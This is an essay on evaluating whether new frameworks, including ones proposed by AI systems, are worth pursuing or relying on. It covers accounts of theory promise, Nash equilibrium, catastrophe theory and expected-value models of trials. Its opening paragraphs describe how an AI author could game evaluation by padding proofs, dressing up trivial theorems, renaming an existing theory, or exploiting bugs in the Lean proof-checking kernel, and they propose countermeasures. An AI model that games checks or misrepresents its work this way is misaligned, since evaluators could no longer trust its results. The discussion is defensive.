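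AI agents can easily produce trivial theorems and make them look deep. Gangloff found that mathematicians tend to single out theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements. But a proof's length partly reflects how much effort went into shortening it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis became more than 200 times shorter in five days while its statements stayed the same. An AI author could also pad its proofs with almost no effort. Evaluators can guard against both problems by giving credit only for problems from the sealed pool and by measuring the shortest proof that independent agents can find.

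Renamed concepts are harder to catch. An author can take a little-known theory, give everything in it new names and present its theorems as early successes. Evaluators could assign a separate team of agents to look for a translation from the new framework into an existing theory and to prove in Lean that the two sets of definitions are equivalent. If the team succeeds, the old theory should become the rival framework in the trial, and the new one should get credit only for what it adds. If the team fails, the framework may still be a renamed theory.

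An agent might also try to deceive the program that checks the proofs. Every Lean proof must pass a small trusted program called the kernel, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. The standard precaution is to run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Rubinstein's check of the short proof of the Riemann hypothesis used six checkers.

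These safeguards protect the count of solved problems better than they protect other measures, because an accepted proof of a problem the author did not choose is hard to fake. Claims about elegance, unification or promise are easier to fake because they depend on a reader's impression.

### Has a machine proposed a framework that people adopted?

None of the AI achievements described here is a framework that a machine proposed and people then adopted. HR produced the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. Colton published results about these numbers, then learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990 under another name. In any case, they are a single concept with a few theorems, not a framework. Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, produced conjectures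 about graphs that mathematicians later proved or refuted, but the conjectures used ordinary definitions.

The achievements of 2026 were far greater, but Gangloff wrote in November that AI had made them within "a relatively fixed conceptual framework", in pursuit of objectives people had already stated. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might become an exception. It contains new ideas and settles the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Torres notes that number theorists are already discussing what else those ideas could lead to. At the start of December 2026 the proof was two weeks old, and nobody had had time to show that its ideas solve a family of other problems.

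## How should an evaluator choose when the signs are weak?

A funder has to decide whether to support work on a new framework long before its fruitfulness is clear. This decision takes less evidence than predicting success, because it also depends on what the work would cost and what people could learn from it.

Scientists have often worked on ideas they did not believe. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) describes how many nineteenth-century chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research without accepting it. One of them, Edward Frankland, used the theory "as a useful ladder" but did not want to be a "blind believer" in it.

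The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that someone who wants true beliefs should work on the best-supported theory, because developing a doubtful one probably leads to more falsehoods. Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis on the economics of research, answers that a reliable test of a false theory produces the truth that the theory is false. The work can also be useful in other ways. By the end of 1990, physicists regarded the "fifth force", a proposed weak force with a range of about 100 metres, as refuted. Some kept running the experiments because the apparatus already existed and could detect other departures from Newton's law of gravity.

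### Four accounts of promise

Laudan advised accepting the theory that has solved the most problems, but pursuing the tradition that is now solving them fastest. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that a tradition may be solving problems slowly only because few people are working on it. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived, and Nash equilibrium had a similar lull. In von Eckardt's version of the rule, a high rate makes pursuit rational, but nothing follows from a low one. That version would not have counted against either framework during its lull, but it would not have counted in its favor either.

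Rates can mislead even when there is a history to measure. Whitt reports that in the 1880s the chemist J. H. van 't Hoff judged the kinetic theory of gases by its fruits, as if it were an investment, and concluded that its return barely matched the going interest rate of 4% and that it was not worth pursuing. The theory later became part of statistical mechanics.

Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, looked for several signs of promise instead of a single rate. The philosopher Jamie Shaw summarizes her view as requiring an idea to be empirically fertile and conceptually viable. In 2014, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed four criteria: potential explanatory power, potential consistency, potential inferential density (many logical connections) and a programme for further research. They wanted science to have alternatives ready in case an accepted theory fails, so they gave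 more weight to what an idea might become than to what it could not yet explain.

Duerr and Fischer weigh the virtues an idea may come to have, such as accuracy, unification and explanatory power, against the effort of developing it. Simplicity, links to established knowledge, and analogies that let researchers reuse their skills all reduce that effort. The evaluator should know the field and be impartial. To decide how much each virtue counts, evaluators compare their weights with theories they admire and with their general views about science, and adjust all three until they fit together. The result is a qualitative judgment, and competent evaluators may disagree.

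This account addresses costs directly, so it suits an evaluator with a limited budget. But if evaluators tune their weights to admired theories, such as relativity and the modern theory of evolution, selection bias may distort them. Evaluators could reduce this bias by also checking the weights against theories that looked good at first but failed.

### Two old cases

The table applies the four accounts to the evidence available at the time.

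| Account | Nash equilibrium in 1951 | Catastrophe theory in 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laudan | Unclear, as two years is too short for a reliable rate | Pursue it, since new models were appearing quickly in many fields |
| Whitt | Doubtful, because the definition was sound but the first experiment went badly | Pursue it in physics, where it had led to confirmed predictions |
| Šešelja and Straßer | Pursue it, because it had a plan for cooperative games and agreed with the minimax theorem | Pursue it, because it promised wide explanations and had a routine for building models |
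| Duerr and Fischer | Pursue it, because it was cheap to develop and might replace two theories with one | Pursue it in physics; elsewhere, the answer depends on the weight given to unification |

Laudan's verdict on catastrophe theory depends on what counts as a solved problem. In Laudan (1981), *The Philosophy of Progress*, a theory solves a problem if the theory and the starting conditions together entail a description of the facts that pose the problem. Zeeman's model of the dog meets this criterion, because the cusp it assumes implies that an angry, frightened dog will suddenly attack or flee. Laudan admitted that the approach still needed clear rules for telling problems apart and weighing them.

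All four accounts support at least some work on catastrophe theory, which was good advice because the theory proved useful in optics. Only Šešelja and Straßer's and Duerr and Fischer's clearly support work on Nash equilibrium. An evaluator could not have used any of the accounts to predict how differently the two frameworks would turn out, but did not need to, because it was reasonable for a few people to spend a few years finding out. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, distinguish what a community should pursue from what each member should. In 1951 some, but not all, economists should have worked on Nash's idea.

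### Doubts about any general criterion

Shaw collected seven such criteria in 2022 and argued that all of them may be self-defeating. The blog post *What Should We Do in Science?* sets out the argument, which Shaw takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Evaluators judge a new idea by what they already know, but research on the idea may change what they know. Galileo's work, for instance, fitted badly with the science of his day. Evaluators would need to judge an idea by the knowledge that the research will produce, so they could recognise worthwhile research only afterwards.

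Nyrup repeats a good reply by the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Suppose one of two roads round a mountain is usually clear and the other is often blocked. An avalanche might close either in the next five minutes, but it still makes sense to take the one that is usually clear. Unfortunately, nobody has counted how often different kinds of frameworks have failed.

Shaw's argument also has less force against a decision to run a trial. The blog post points out that people can judge whether an experiment on fusion power will give a clear answer without knowing what the answer will be. An evaluator can likewise judge whether a trial will be informative without foreseeing what the framework will lead to.

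King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, agrees with Shaw that a general account may be impossible, because good criteria depend on the circumstances. Particle physicists have found no particles beyond their standard theory since discovering the Higgs boson in 2012, and a more powerful collider is decades away. King argues they are therefore right to work on complicated, narrow models if the models are radically new or easy to test with existing machines.

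Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, proposes judging each criterion against several possible futures of science. Following Šešelja and Straßer's criteria, for example, would prepare a field for crises but waste effort if none came. In 1951 an evaluator might have imagined one future in which economists kept asking how an economy reaches equilibrium, and another in which they turned to bargaining between a few large firms. A criterion that rewards answers to a field's current questions would have favoured Nash's framework only in the second future. The exercise is useful but covers only the futures that somebody thinks of, and hardly anybody in 1951 would have thought of using the framework to study animal behaviour.

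Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, judge a project by how it responds to experiments, other models and changes in its uses, and would adjust its support as it develops. This makes the decision less final, so an early mistake does less harm. But funders might cut off a project that is slow only because few people work on it, so a small amount of support should continue through a lull.

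### A bet that will probably lose

Some invented numbers show why weak signs can be enough. In the earlier example of an early sign, a framework that showed the sign had a 7.5% chance of being fruitful. Suppose that a trial costs 1 unit and reveals whether the framework is fruitful, and that a success is worth 50 units. The expected return is

0.075 × 50 = 3.75

The trial is worth making even though it has a more than 90% chance of failing. Without the sign, its chance of success would be 1%, below the break-even chance of 2%, and its expected return would be 0.5, so it would not be worth making.

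The return of 3.75 is an average over many trials. If the trials are independent, a funder who pays for ten has a 54% chance of at least one success, and one who pays for thirty has a 90% chance. A funder who can afford only one trial will probably lose the money.

King objects that nobody can fill in such models with real values. That is true, but rough guesses can be enough to decide. The trial is worthwhile as long as a success is worth more than about 13 units. If the trial detects only 40% of fruitful frameworks, the expected return falls to 1.5, which still exceeds the cost.

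### A thousand frameworks at once

Suppose an AI system offers 1,000 frameworks, of which ten are fruitful. At the same rates, 107 show the sign, including eight of the fruitful ones. If money were the only limit, a funder should try all 107, spending 107 units to gain about 400.

But an expert has to judge what each result means. Suppose that each trial takes an expert one week and that the available experts have 20 weeks between them. A framework with an expected return of 3.75 is then worth trying only if no better candidate needs the same week. Reading the proposals also takes time. At half an hour each, 1,000 frameworks would take 500 hours, or more than 12 of the 20 weeks. Nyrup quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who received about fifty preprints a week and could not give them all a fair hearing.

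Programs can save much of this time. Suppose they recognise the sign as well as experts do, and that 40% of the fruitful frameworks and 2% of the others pass trials by AI agents, as in the earlier example. About five of the 107 would pass, and about three of those would be fruitful. The experts could examine these five and spend their other 15 weeks on frameworks that failed the trials, 4.7% of which are fruitful.

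| How the experts use their 20 weeks | Fruitful frameworks found, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Read all 1,000, then try as many as time allows | 0.6 |
| Let programs look for the sign, then try 20 that show it | 1.5 |
| Let agents try all 107 first, then examine those that pass and 15 others | 3.9 |

The experts should also avoid spending their weeks on near-copies of one idea, which an AI system may offer in large numbers. If each framework has a 7.5% chance of success, two independent ones have a 14.4% chance of producing at least one success, while two variants that succeed or fail together still have a 7.5% chance. Šešelja and colleagues also point out that the best set of theories need not include the best single theory, since one demanding project can use up resources that would have supported two good ones.

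These gains disappear if the AI system learns to imitate the sign. If half of the unfruitful frameworks showed it, only 1.6% of all frameworks with the sign would be fruitful. The expected return would be 0.8, less than the effort a trial takes. Experts should therefore spend a few weeks on frameworks picked at random, with and without the sign, to find out whether it still predicts fruitfulness.

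### From cheap checks to reliance

Starting with a small trial can make a losing project worthwhile. Suppose that developing a framework fully takes 20 units of effort, and that a success is worth 50 units before subtracting that effort. With a 7.5% chance of success, full development would lose on average. Now suppose an agent trial takes 0.1 unit, about 5% of such frameworks would pass, and 62% of those would be fruitful. Developing only the frameworks that pass gives an average gain of about 0.4 unit for each framework tried.

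The table sets out a procedure that follows from this.

| Stage | Work | Evidence needed to begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap checks | Programs check the proofs, test the definitions and search for an older theory that says the same thing | None |
| Small trials | Agents use the framework on problems its author did not choose, and then a few people work with it for some months | The definitions apply to some cases and exclude others, and a result bears on a question people already had |
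| Larger programme | Several groups develop it for a few years, with yearly reviews | It beat a rival in a trial that another group repeated, and somebody other than the author used it to solve a second problem |
| Reliance | People act on its results | It has a record in the same kind of use, with a failure rate low enough for the stakes |

The quick checks catch definitions that nothing satisfies. For example, no whole number is both greater than 10 and less than 5, so every theorem about such numbers is true, and a proof checker would accept both the theorem that they are all prime and the theorem that none is.

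An evaluator should use these checks to reject a framework only for faults that more work would not fix. Doob complained about gaps in Shannon's proofs, and Grassmann's contemporaries could not get through his philosophy. Agents could now try to fill such gaps, or restate a framework in ordinary terms, before anybody judges it.

A larger programme needs evidence from people other than the author, because an author can choose problems that suit the framework. If the framework makes claims about the world, its supporters should also say what they will measure, as Johnson and Lacher asked of catastrophe theory. Support should shrink if nobody outside the original group uses the framework after several years of serious attempts, but a lack of users means little if nobody has tried it.

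### Why reliance needs more than promise

A failed trial wastes only what people put into it, but a failure of something people rely on can do far more harm. In an example Nyrup takes from the philosopher Philip Quinn, a tiger skin is worth more than a rabbit skin, but a hunter who kills only half the time should hunt rabbits, because a wounded tiger is dangerous.

Suppose engineers can save 1 unit by using a new framework to show that a control system is safe, and an accident would cost 1,000 units. They should use it only if the chance that it is right exceeds 99.9%. A framework that has passed an agent trial is far below this standard, because it has only a 62% chance of being fruitful, and even a fruitful framework can be wrong in a particular case. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 independent uses without a failure.

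Checking a proof by computer catches mistakes in its reasoning, but not in its model or definitions. A proof that a controller will never let an aircraft stall can pass the check and still be wrong about the real aircraft if it models the air badly or defines a stall incorrectly. People who did not write the framework should therefore compare its definitions with the real system.

The record should also come from the kind of use being evaluated. Nyrup notes that it is often better to ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose than whether to accept it outright. For example, engineers could rely on Shannon's theorem for telephone lines when psychologists could not use it reliably for perception.

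Engineers can collect this record before they depend on the framework. They can do the calculations for each bridge with both the old and new methods, and build to the more cautious result until they have enough cases to compare.
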